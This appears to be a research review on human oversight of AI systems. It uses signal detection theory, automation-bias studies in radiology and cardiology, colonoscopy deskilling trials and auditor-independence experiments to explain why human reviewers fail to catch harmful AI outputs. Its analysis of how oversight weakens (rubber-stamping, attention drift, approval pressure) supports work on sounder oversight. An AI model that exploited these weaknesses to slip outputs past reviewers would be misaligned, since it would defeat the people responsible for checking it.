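A frightened reviewer and an ignorant one can approve the same harmful outputs. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to distinguish these cases by measuring a reviewer's sensitivity (d′), her ability to tell harmful outputs from acceptable ones, separately from her criterion for refusing. The theory also applies to unfair outputs if someone first chooses a standard of fairness. Otherwise, a reviewer who accurately applies a different standard from the auditor's would appear to have poor sensitivity.

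In the usual version of the model, every output makes the reviewer suspicious to some degree. Her suspicion of sound outputs follows a bell curve, and her suspicion of harmful outputs follows a second bell curve of the same width, further up the scale. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. She refuses any output that makes her more suspicious than her threshold. If *z* converts a proportion into the matching position on a standard bell curve, then

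d′ = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false refusal rate).

Suppose Ruth starts with a catch rate of 80% and a false refusal rate of 2%. Her d′ is 0.84 − (−2.05), or about 2.9. Her manager then penalises refusals, and her catch rate falls to 10%. She can still see the problems as well as before, so her d′ has not changed, which means her false refusal rate must have fallen to about 0.0015%, or one sound output in nearly 70,000. Her colleague Paul started with the same rates, but he has relied on the system for so long that he has lost much of his skill. His catch rate has also fallen to 10%, but his false refusal rate is still 2%, so his d′ is now only −1.28 − (−2.05), or about 0.8.

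| Invented reviewer | Catch rate | False refusal rate | d′ | Refusals among 20 harmful and 980 sound outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth before the pressure | 80% | 2% | 2.9 | 16 harmful, about 20 sound |
| Ruth under pressure | 10% | 0.0015% | 2.9 | 2 harmful, almost no sound |
| Paul after losing skill | 10% | 2% | 0.8 | 2 harmful, about 20 sound |

If Ruth could refuse safely, she could go back to her old threshold and catch 80% of flawed outputs again, but safe refusal would not restore Paul's skill. If he only became readier to refuse, he would have to refuse about 53% of sound outputs to catch 80% of flawed ones, so he needs training or better information. More training would be an inefficient remedy for Ruth, because at the threshold she uses under pressure, she would need a d′ of about 5 to catch 80%.

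The thresholds also correspond to degrees of confidence. Suppose Ruth knows that 2% of dates are harmful and draws the right conclusions from what she sees. Before the pressure, she refused any date with more than about an 11% chance of being harmful. Under pressure, she refuses only when she is more than 98% sure that a date is harmful, so she might honestly say that she still speaks up whenever she is certain.

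This model simplifies how real reviewers behave. A reviewer who knows she won't dare to refuse has little reason to read carefully, so pressure may eventually lower d′ as well, and removing the threat would not restore it at once. The 0.0015% figure comes from the far tail of the bell curve, where small errors in the model matter most, but the contrast between almost no false refusals and about 20 is much more robust. An auditor also needs to know which outputs were harmful, which is one reason to plant errors. Finally, the model leaves out causal power, since it counts a refusal as a catch even if someone else overrules it.

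When d′ is low, the next step is to find out why. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) sets out three requirements for the task: the relevant information must be available, the reviewer must notice it, and she must interpret it correctly. A permission prompt that doesn't show what a script will do fails the first requirement, so training a programmer to read such prompts more attentively would not help.

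### Can better design make oversight work?

The best argument for optimism is that reviewers often fail for known reasons, many of which employers and designers can change. Failure by reviewers who have too little time, poor information and a target to meet is weak evidence of how they would do without those handicaps. Sterz and colleagues suggest training people on real system errors, letting them form their own view before they see the output, and selecting which outputs need their attention. They also describe a method where the system proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, the system goes ahead with it. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. For certain tasks, decisions are more accurate when people can choose only from this set.

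Other experiments partly support the optimists. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* describes two online experiments in which people checked information that an AI system had extracted. Changing what they learned beforehand, or how the information appeared during the check, significantly affected how well they detected errors. The choice of reviewer may matter too, since Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) found that participants who were sceptical of AI detected errors more reliably than those who favoured automation.

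*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* reports an experiment in which requiring an independent assessment did not make physicians' oversight more effective. The paper suggests that hospitals and developers may be better placed than a busy physician to find malfunctions, because they can monitor many cases at once.

Designing oversight includes designing the reviewer's job. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, held four workshops with 12 people with experience marking student work. The participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds per answer. Most began by re-marking everything themselves, which they found inefficient and frustrating. They then looked for ways to focus on the cases that mattered, such as unusual answers or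 students who were about to fail.

When participants designed their own interfaces on paper, two of the four groups left out the accept-or-reject decision for each answer. They wanted a single button to finish the task, partly because deciding on every answer drew them back into marking. This is awkward for approval steps, which depend on someone deciding on each output. The result suggests that a reviewer may do better with fewer, carefully chosen cases, though whoever chooses them also determines which errors the reviewer can catch.

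Faas and colleagues combined these findings with a psychological model of good work, in which a job should be stimulating, allow mastery and autonomy, provide contact with other people and make tolerable demands. Their 12 design considerations include showing reviewers what their interventions achieved and avoiding conflicts between reviewers' roles. One participant felt bad about taking marks away from students, while another enjoyed looking for students whom the system might fail unfairly. Ruth might find her work more meaningful if the insurer showed her which patients her refusals had helped.

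The workshops did not measure whether the designs would raise catch rates, and some designs might lower them. One group wanted a penguin that would dance or smile at good answers, and Faas and colleagues warn that making an AI system seem human can increase bias. They also accept that an interface may not stop a reviewer with conflicting interests from doing the job badly. The designs would not protect Ruth from her manager, though they could help with boredom and confusion about the role.

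### Green's case for justifying the system first

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that governments have been far too ready to assume that oversight will work. He examined 41 policies on human oversight and found two flaws, the first being that people cannot reliably do what the policies ask of them, according to most of the evidence. In London, for example, police officers judged three times as many matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct as actually were. Green thinks poor training is only part of the problem. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to find its mistakes, even though judging the quality of a prediction can be harder than making one.

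The second flaw is that the promise of a human reviewer makes bad systems seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that if scores are not allowed to change sentences, there is no reason to use them, and if they are allowed to, judges' discretion has not removed the court's concerns about the scores' accuracy and fairness.

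Part of Green's argument would hold even if reviewers caught every error, which makes it the strongest part. A perfect reviewer of facial recognition would reject every false match, but the police would still be using the system for surveillance. The system would also become harder to oppose, because its supporters could point to the reviewer's success.

Green therefore proposes that agencies justify an algorithm in writing before they use it. They would first ask whether the use is so unjust that they should rule it out, and then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. If it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm can do most or all of the deciding. In the remaining cases, people should decide unless rigorous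 research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions. Agencies would run experiments with laypeople and then with practitioners, and the public or a democratically accountable body would have to approve the written justification.

Adam-Prassl (2026) is similarly sceptical in *The Right to a Human Decision*. He concludes that the GDPR's right to a human decision has failed in all of its purposes, from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity. He wants the law to find ways to foster human agency beyond putting people in the loop.

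There are some good replies to Green. He cites a study in which child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors, so failure is common but not inevitable. He also says it is an open question how far better design could improve oversight. The agency that writes the justification may badly want the system, which gives it much the same conflict of interest as a reviewer under pressure. And experiments need an agreed measure of success, which is easier to find for injuries than for fairness.

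Supporters of better design also want tests, so the main disagreement is about what to do before there are results. Green would presume that oversight is ineffective until the agency shows otherwise. He wrote about governments, not private insurers, but the presumption seems right for decisions like Ruth's because any mistakes would harm patients while the insurer improved its approval step. It is less compelling for a coding agent working on files that nobody needs, where a failed experiment does little damage.

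### Rubber stamps and people who take the blame

Policies that require a person in the process give organisations a reason to add one who does very little. In *Liable, but Not in Control*, Wagner uses the term "quasi-automation" for cases where people merely rubber-stamp automated decisions. A witness before Canada's parliament (openparliament.ca) described a process in which someone looks over the result for three to five seconds, and said that human intervention is meaningful only with enough time, training and support. Wagner and colleagues (2025) would also ask what options and data people receive and what liability they bear for their decisions.

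Review time alone is a poor test of oversight. A programmer may need only three seconds to see that a command only lists the files in a folder. Ruth could spend an hour studying a predicted date and learn nothing about the patients behind the prediction. A very short review is a good reason to measure the catch rate, but it does not prove that the rate is low.

Somebody still has to answer for the decisions of a partly automated system. Madeleine Clare Elish's 2019 article on "moral crumple zones" describes how a human operator can absorb the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas the operator protects the system and often the organisations behind it.

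Green gives an example from Detroit, where police wrongly arrested a man after a facial recognition system produced an incorrect match. The companies behind the system blamed its users, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", though he had himself admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators could have been more careful, but they had not chosen the system. The EDPS warns against using human reviewers to deflect accountability in this way.

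Unfair blame and useless review are separate problems. A reviewer could catch 80% of harmful outputs and still be blamed for the other 20%, including ones that nobody in her position could have recognised. But some reviewers do deserve blame. Sterz and colleagues hold that a reviewer is not morally responsible if she lacks causal power, knowledge or self-control, but is responsible if she has all three and approves out of fear. Green would not make operators immune, but would reduce their accountability if nobody could reasonably have expected them to provide the oversight, or if the agency should not have been using the algorithm.

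### Building distrust into the institution

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that reviewers will sometimes fail and asks how institutions can limit the damage. He draws on the idea that citizens can reasonably trust a democracy because its institutions do not rely solely on trust in the people who run them. Elections and independent courts guard against officials who may be incompetent or have bad motives. Laux likewise divides overseers' weaknesses into lack of competence and wrong incentives, which correspond fairly closely to system dependence and employer dependence.

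He also distinguishes overseers by when they act. First-degree overseers, such as Ruth, can change a decision before it is made. Second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, can only correct it afterwards. His six principles apply to one or both groups:

- Institutions should justify their oversight, with evidence that it works.
- Auditors should serve for limited periods, so that they depend less on repeat business from the firms they audit.
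- Several people should make decisions together.
- No single oversight institution should accumulate too much power.
- People affected by a decision should be able to appeal or go to court.
- The public should be able to see how oversight works and how well it performs.

Laux expects every principle to improve incentives wherever it applies, but he is less sure that the principles will improve competence. For example, rotating auditors makes them harder to capture but gives them less time to learn the job, and groups can amplify individual mistakes as well as correct them.

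The value of collective review depends heavily on the reviewers' independence. The EU's AI Act requires at least two people to confirm the results of certain biometric identification systems. Laux thinks two are usually too few to gain much from pooling their judgements, and that a rule meant to improve competence should add a third. But two can help if either can block an output. If Ruth and an equally skilled colleague each catch 80% of harmful dates and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 96%, though the false refusal rate rises from 2% to about 4%.

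Now suppose both fear the same manager and each catches only 10%. Even if their mistakes were independent, they would catch just 19% together. In practice both would probably refuse the same few flagrant dates, so their joint rate would stay near 10%, little better than one reviewer alone.

Laux's approach risks directing distrust at the reviewer when the employer is causing the problem. He suggests considering whether overseers should be liable for intentional or negligent failures. Liability might give Ruth a reason to resist her manager, but if the insurer also denies her the time or information she needs, liability could make her a moral crumple zone. Appeals and outside audits are safer in this respect because they can examine the insurer's conduct as well as hers.

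Gaube and colleagues give a more detailed division of labour, in which real-time overseers deal with single outputs. Systemic overseers study results over days or weeks and can retrain the system or change how people use it, while compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. Ruth cannot tell from one patient's file whether the system regularly predicts stays that are too short for people with heart failure, but someone with the outcomes of thousands of patients might be able to. Part of her system dependence comes from her position, and training would not remove that part.

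Adding overseers can also lead each one to leave the work to the others. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two official overseers, they found a risk that responsibility would become diffuse. They recommend that organisations write down each person's duties, authority and reporting line.

Their framework also treats fear a little differently from Sterz and colleagues' account. It counts willingness, along with authority and skill, as part of a person's capacity to intervene, and it makes the feasibility of an intervention depend partly on the economic and reputational losses it would cause. A refusal could therefore be possible in theory but not viable. But the framework doesn't separate losses to the organisation from losses to the reviewer. Ruth should give some weight to the expense of a longer stay, since money spent on unnecessary care is a real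 loss, but she should not have to weigh a patient's recovery against her own job.

Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance as a threat to effective oversight. Such targets can also affect people well above the reviewer. If the people who audit Ruth's approvals report to the executive who sets her target, they too have a reason not to find problems.

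## Studies of reviewers who rely on the machine

Even if everyone above Ruth wanted her to find problems, she would have less reason to look as the system improved. Suppose that checking a date takes her five minutes and that she catches 80% of the harmful ones. If 20% of dates are harmful, each catch takes her about half an hour. If 2% are harmful, each takes more than five hours, and at 0.2%, more than 50. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon on how motivating people to check an AI system may become harder and more expensive as the system becomes more reliable, although its rare failures can still be damaging.

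### How attention moves elsewhere

Psychologists described this pattern long before current AI systems existed. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey attributed it largely to how people divide their attention. People with several tasks stop watching the automated one and attend to those that seem to need them, which is sensible until the automation fails.

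Doctors seem to do the same with AI. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during a bowel examination when an AI tool was marking possible growths. It also cites a mammography study in which doctors detected less when they merely expected AI support.

Skill may fade more slowly. In a letter responding to that paper, with the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) distinguish automation bias, an immediate failure of judgement, from what they call skill reallocation. When a tool reliably takes over part of a job, clinicians practise that part less and put their effort elsewhere. The researchers consider this harmless unless an institution loses the skills it needs when the tool is absent or wrong. That exception matters at an approval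 step, because the reviewer's job is to catch the tool's errors.

A reviewer may also never learn that her attention has drifted. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) notes that physicians often get no feedback on whether their diagnoses were right. They therefore cannot tell whether the advice they followed was good. Ruth is in the same position if nobody tells her which patients went home too early.

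### When the advice is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

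| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gap between the columns overstates the harm from bad advice, because correct suggestions probably helped some radiologists reach 80%. Catch rates may also have been somewhat higher than the figures in the last column, since the scale has several categories and a radiologist could reject a wrong suggestion but choose another wrong rating. Even so, the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the mammograms with wrong suggestions right. The simulated system was wrong in 30% of the later cases, which should have given them many chances to become suspicious.

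A trial published in November 2026, *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would notice a system getting worse. Its 48 participants classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system, which they were told had been 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had edited the system's answers so that 90% were correct in the first block of ten recordings, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth.

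When the system was 90% accurate, the participants were right 81% of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every answer. In the last block, the system was always wrong and the participants were right 58% of the time. Because there were only two possible answers, 58% was also their catch rate. Relying on the system still made them less accurate. Half of the participants had classified each sound on their own before seeing the system's answer, and these unaided classifications did not get significantly worse over the four blocks. From the second block on, the final answers were less accurate than the unaided ones.

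The trial doesn't report a false refusal rate for the first block, but the accuracy figures put limits on it. If participants never caught the system's one wrong answer, they must have rejected about 9% of its correct answers to end up at 81% accuracy. If they always caught it, they must have rejected about 21%. Out of 1,000 outputs, 20 of them harmful, a reviewer who caught 58% of the harmful ones and refused 10% of the sound ones would stop about 12 harmful outputs and 98 sound ones. Her employer would probably press her to refuse less often, and would have some good reasons for it.

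Only 12.5% of participants mentioned the system's falling reliability unprompted, and 37.5% reported it when asked directly about changes. Their average trust in the system fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants who judged each sound first also became less confident in their own unaided judgements, though these were as good as before. The paper tentatively suggests that they doubted themselves instead of the machine.

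The sample included 18 final-year medical students, though experience did not affect the results. A more serious problem is that in the last block the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction. That block's results can't show how physicians would respond to wrong answers alone. Real systems also tend to fail less dramatically, which could make their failures harder to spot.

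### Judging before seeing the answer

One popular remedy is to make reviewers commit to a judgement before they see the system's. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* illustrates the reason with RisCanvi, which predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see RisCanvi's assessment and press one button to validate it or another to modify it, without recording a separate opinion. The paper argues that this probably encourages compliance, because officials start from the machine's answer. They agree with RisCanvi 96.8% of the time, though the high rate could have other explanations.

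Zana Buçinca and colleagues reported in 2021 that such techniques, known as cognitive forcing, can reduce overreliance on AI. The heart-sound researchers expected the same result but didn't find it. In the last block, participants who had judged first were right 52% of the time, barely better than chance, while those who saw the system's answer first were right 65% of the time. With 24 people in each group and such an odd final block, this is weak evidence that judging first does harm. But it is fairly good evidence against relying on judging first as a safeguard, since an independent judgement should have helped most in that block.

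Participants who judged first formed their own view but too often gave it up when the system disagreed. If that is the problem, an organisation could record Ruth's answer before she sees the predicted date, and send the case to a second person whenever the two differ by more than a set amount. Ruth would not have to insist on her answer. This would lead to many unnecessary second reviews when the system was working well, and the second person would need to be independent of both Ruth and the system.

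The trial's paper suggests that judging first may also help reviewers keep their skills, even if it takes longer and doesn't improve their current decisions.

### Written reasons

Another common proposal is for the system to explain its recommendations. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested this with 228 evaluators who screened 48 contest entries. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, the contest was the 2024 Global Health Equity Challenge, and 72 of the evaluators were experts. Some evaluators worked alone, while others saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail each entry, with or without written reasons.

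Over 3,002 decisions, AI-assisted evaluators were 19% more likely to agree with the AI's recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Written reasons increased compliance further but did not improve decisions. Evaluators were more likely to follow a recommendation when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the judging criteria, though such reasons can still be wrong.

Both groups with AI did better than the evaluators working alone, so some of this compliance was worthwhile. A person who follows advice that is better than her own judgement will usually make better decisions, but she will be a worse check on that advice if she follows the bad parts as readily as the good. Lane and colleagues found some evidence of this, since written reasons may have led evaluators to reject more of the unconventional entries with high potential.

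An earlier draft of the study had a more optimistic title, *The Narrative AI Advantage*. More recently, iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reported a harsher conclusion from research with 228 evaluators, that recommendations with explanations may lead to worse decisions than those without. In the different versions, explanations persuade people, but how much damage this does is less settled.

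DHInsights, a health technology outlet, describes a study in which explanations written by a language model did not significantly improve physicians' accuracy but did make their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. That could help a reviewer decide when to ask for a second opinion. The outlet adds that such explanations may be useful when readers have the background knowledge to evaluate them, but a reviewer who depends on the system often lacks that knowledge.

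Explanations also help only if reviewers want them. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed requests for $10,000 loans. Many chose not to find out why an AI system had rated one borrower as riskier than another, even though the answer might have revealed that race or gender influenced the rating. Participants were most likely to decline the explanation when their bonuses depended on repayment.

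### Changing the answer without improving it

Frequent changes to a system's answers are poor evidence of good oversight, even though they suggest that the reviewer is paying attention. Sele and Chugunova (2024) show why in *Putting a human in the loop*. They asked 292 people, most of them students at ETH Zurich, to predict how American high-school students had ranked on a maths test. For each set of five students, participants chose whether to receive predictions from a statistical model or from another person. The experimenters had matched the two sources to give almost identical predictions. Some participants had to submit the prediction as it stood, and the others could adjust it.

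Participants who could adjust predictions did so 63% of the time, and on average they made them slightly worse. Their submitted predictions were off by 18.0 percentiles, compared with 17.4 when nobody could change anything. They adjusted 60% of the predictions with the largest errors, those off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the rest. When they adjusted a prediction with a large error, they also moved it less, by 9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3 for the rest.

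Sele and Chugunova conclude that the participants failed as an emergency brake. The participants did fail, but they may not have been careless. They saw nine facts about each student, such as the family's economic position and the student's favourite subject, and the model used the same facts. A student who did far better than those facts suggest may look just like one who did not. Participants could study the profile carefully and still have no way of knowing which predictions were badly wrong. Ruth would have the same trouble if the insurer showed her only the data the system had used.

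Being able to adjust the predictions did make participants view the model more favorably. Those who could adjust them rated their confidence in them at 48 out of 100, compared with 41 for those who could not, and 73% chose the model over the other person, compared with 66%. This fits Green's worry that a human reviewer makes an automated system more acceptable without making it more accurate.

### Whether the skill fades

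Researchers can use colonoscopy to measure how relying on AI affects skill. Doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, while an AI tool marks suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one. She can catch adenomas the tool misses only if she is able to find them without its help.

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged 27.6 years of experience. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without it. If AI caused the whole drop, patients have good reason to worry about what happens when the tool is off or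 wrong.

The study's design makes that hard to establish. Once the centres had the tool, examinations were randomly assigned by date to be done with or without it, so the researchers could fairly compare the two groups in the same months. But the 28.4% and the 22.4% come from different months, and the study had no similar centres without AI for comparison. Anything else that changed between autumn and winter could account for some of the drop.

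Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Venet Osmani, an outside expert quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, suggested that doctors might have found fewer adenomas because they were busier or more tired. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which would have helped to show whether they were hurrying.

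The patients also differed between the two periods. Those in the second were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after statistical adjustment for age and sex, but researchers can adjust only for differences they have recorded. The two centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls. This could be because relying on AI harmed the best doctors most, or because those centres' rates were high by chance that autumn.

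Another result in the paper makes the explanation less clear. With AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% without it a few months earlier. Trials generally find that these tools raise detection, so something besides the doctors' unaided skill may have changed. The drop could also be chance, because it was not statistically significant. In a reply to letters about the paper, Budzyń and two of his co-authors describe their work as generating a hypothesis, not settling it.

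A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had an AI tool, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the tool, then fell to 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final detection rate differed significantly from its first.

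Both results could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. A temporary loss would fit a change in attention better than a loss of skill. Osmani doubted that doctors with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. The experienced Norwegians also got no measurable benefit from the tool, so perhaps they never relied on it much.

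The two studies also counted different things. The Polish rate included adenomas of any size, and the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed. If doctors had started missing only small growths, that would lower the Polish rate without affecting the Norwegian one. The less experienced Norwegian doctors also took about two years to complete the trial, so ordinary learning could have hidden a small loss of skill.

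Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule periods of work or simulation with the tool switched off. This is a sensible precaution, but the Polish doctors already worked without AI on randomly chosen days, and their detection rate was lower on those days. If they were losing skill or vigilance, switching the tool off now and then was not enough to prevent it. Practice with feedback on what they had missed might work better, though neither study tested that.

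Doctors also have to reject the tool's false alarms. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that AI assistance increases the removal of polyps that are not precancerous by roughly 11% to 39%. Some of this increase probably comes from finding more polyps of every kind, but these removals still did not prevent cancer.

### Sound advice that reviewers reject

Reviewers can trust a system too little as well as too much. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* tested five cardiologists on 200 heart scans, half of which showed severe aortic stenosis, a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. Working alone, the cardiologists misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. The AI system flagged every severe case and some moderate ones, yet the cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate fell only slightly with its help.

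Most of the cardiologists' errors involved patients whose valve was severely narrowed but who had a low pressure difference across it, which makes the condition look milder. The cardiologists kept making these errors even after the system had pointed to the right diagnosis. They read scans faster and more consistently with AI, so they were making some use of it, but they seem to have resisted it in the cases where they most needed it.

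In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), clinicians chose treatments with and without seeing an AI's recommendation about fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They made the same choice as the AI 33% of the time without seeing its recommendation and about 42% of the time after seeing it. If the recommendation never led anyone away from the AI's choice, nearly four in five of the agreements after seeing it would have happened anyway.

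In 3 of 21 decisions, clinicians were so sure of their own choice that they didn't mention the advice, although they knew it was there. Others criticised the advice without reconsidering their own view. They may have been right to do so, because there was no agreed correct treatment to compare their choices with.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* describes a tendency for experts to discount advice even when it is better than their own judgement, and for novices to follow bad advice. The radiologists partly fit this pattern, since the most experienced were the best at resisting wrong suggestions but still followed many of them. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical is therefore a poor remedy by itself. It might have helped the radiologists, but it would probably have made the cardiologists perform worse, because it makes reviewers refuse advice more often without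 helping them tell good advice from bad.

### What disagreement cost the participants

Almost nobody in these experiments risked anything by disagreeing with the machine. The physicians in the heart-sound trial were volunteers who answered anonymously. Sele and Chugunova paid participants an average bonus of 6.10 Swiss francs for accuracy, and nobody lost money for departing from a prediction. Unlike Ruth, the participants could refuse safely, and they still let many errors through.

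It is harder to say how Ruth's catch rate would compare with theirs. She might take more care than a volunteer because a real patient could suffer, or less because her manager wants the date approved. The Polish and Norwegian doctors had real patients and jobs, but neither study measured the consequences a doctor faced for disagreeing with the tool, and there is no sign that anyone at their hospitals wanted them to find fewer growths.

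Even without a hostile manager, a doctor may find it less risky to agree with the AI than to defend an override that turns out to be wrong, according to Allan Tucker, another expert quoted by the Science Media Centre.

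## Experiments on reviewers whose pay or standing depends on the answer

The best evidence on how a reviewer's income affects her answers comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which did not involve AI. Since 1996, the state's more polluting plants have had to submit a yearly audit of their emissions to the regulator. Most plants choose and pay a private firm to do the audit, so auditors who report high readings risk losing a client. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial that changed this arrangement for 233 of 473 plants.

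At those 233 plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'. The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the trial, the engineers took readings at a sample of those plants too, so the researchers could compare reported and true pollution in both groups.

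An audit works much like an approval step if we treat a reading within the legal limit as approval and a reading over it as refusal. The trial's estimates then give the highest catch rate the auditors could have had.

| | Plant hires the auditor | Assigned auditor, central pay and checks |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap between auditors' and engineers' readings | 0.30 standard deviations too low | About 0.09 too low |
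| Readings over the limit, according to engineers | 44.3% | 38.5% |
| Readings over the limit, according to auditors | 15.5% | 33.1% |
| Highest possible catch rate | 35% | 86% |

The catch rates are upper limits because some of the readings that auditors put over the limit may really have been under it.

Many of the auditors the plants hired probably never measured anything. The plants paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, less than it usually cost to take the readings. For one air pollutant, auditors reported readings just under the limit at 73% of these plants, while the engineers found such readings at only 19%. This supports the earlier suspicion that a reviewer whose refusals are unwelcome may stop checking.

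Two existing rules failed to keep auditors in Gujarat honest while the plants they audited were paying them. The regulator could strike off firms that filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. The second rule is close to Laux's proposal that auditors serve for limited periods.

Honest audits also led some plants to pollute less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group than in the comparison group. Part of that difference came from a few extremely dirty comparison plants, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if their readings are capped. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator rarely closed plants for small violations, so most plants had little to fear from an accurate report.

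### Which change made the difference?

The trial cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Random assignment, central pay, a higher fee and repeat readings were introduced together, and the sample was too small to test them separately. Duflo and colleagues think some of them would have failed alone. With central pay but no random assignment, for example, plants could still choose a lenient auditor.

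When the accuracy bonus began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the treatment group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, although the researchers did not randomise its timing. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants in the treatment group than at other plants. The improvement therefore can't be due only to better firms joining the scheme.

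An insurer that moved Ruth's appraisal to another department but never checked her decisions would copy only a small part of what the trial changed.

The trial is strong evidence that a reviewer's answers can depend heavily on who pays her, but weaker evidence about how much Ruth's catch rate would rise. The auditors were an unusually pure case of employer dependence, because the plants paid them to say yes. They had no system dependence, because they could measure the pollution properly once someone covered the cost. The engineers could establish the right answer within weeks, while nobody may ever know how long Ruth's patient should have stayed. Regulators, auditors and plants all agreed before the trial that the old system's reports were unreliable. An approval step with more conscientious reviewers would have less room to improve.

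### Bias that the reviewer doesn't notice

Some reviewers with a conflict of interest may sincerely believe the convenient answer, unlike an auditor who knowingly invents a reading. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, found that people's judgements shifted towards the interests of the side they were affiliated with. The shift appeared in private judgements as well as public statements, even when participants had clear incentives to be objective.

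Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore described a similar experiment in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2002. Participants read the same information about a fictional company that was for sale, and some played the buyer's or the seller's auditor. The researchers then offered the auditors a reward if their private estimates of the company's value matched those of impartial experts. The sellers' auditors still gave estimates about 30% higher than the buyers' auditors. If they had only been trying to please their clients, the reward for accuracy should have removed this gap.

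*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this process "moral seduction" and uses it to explain why professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

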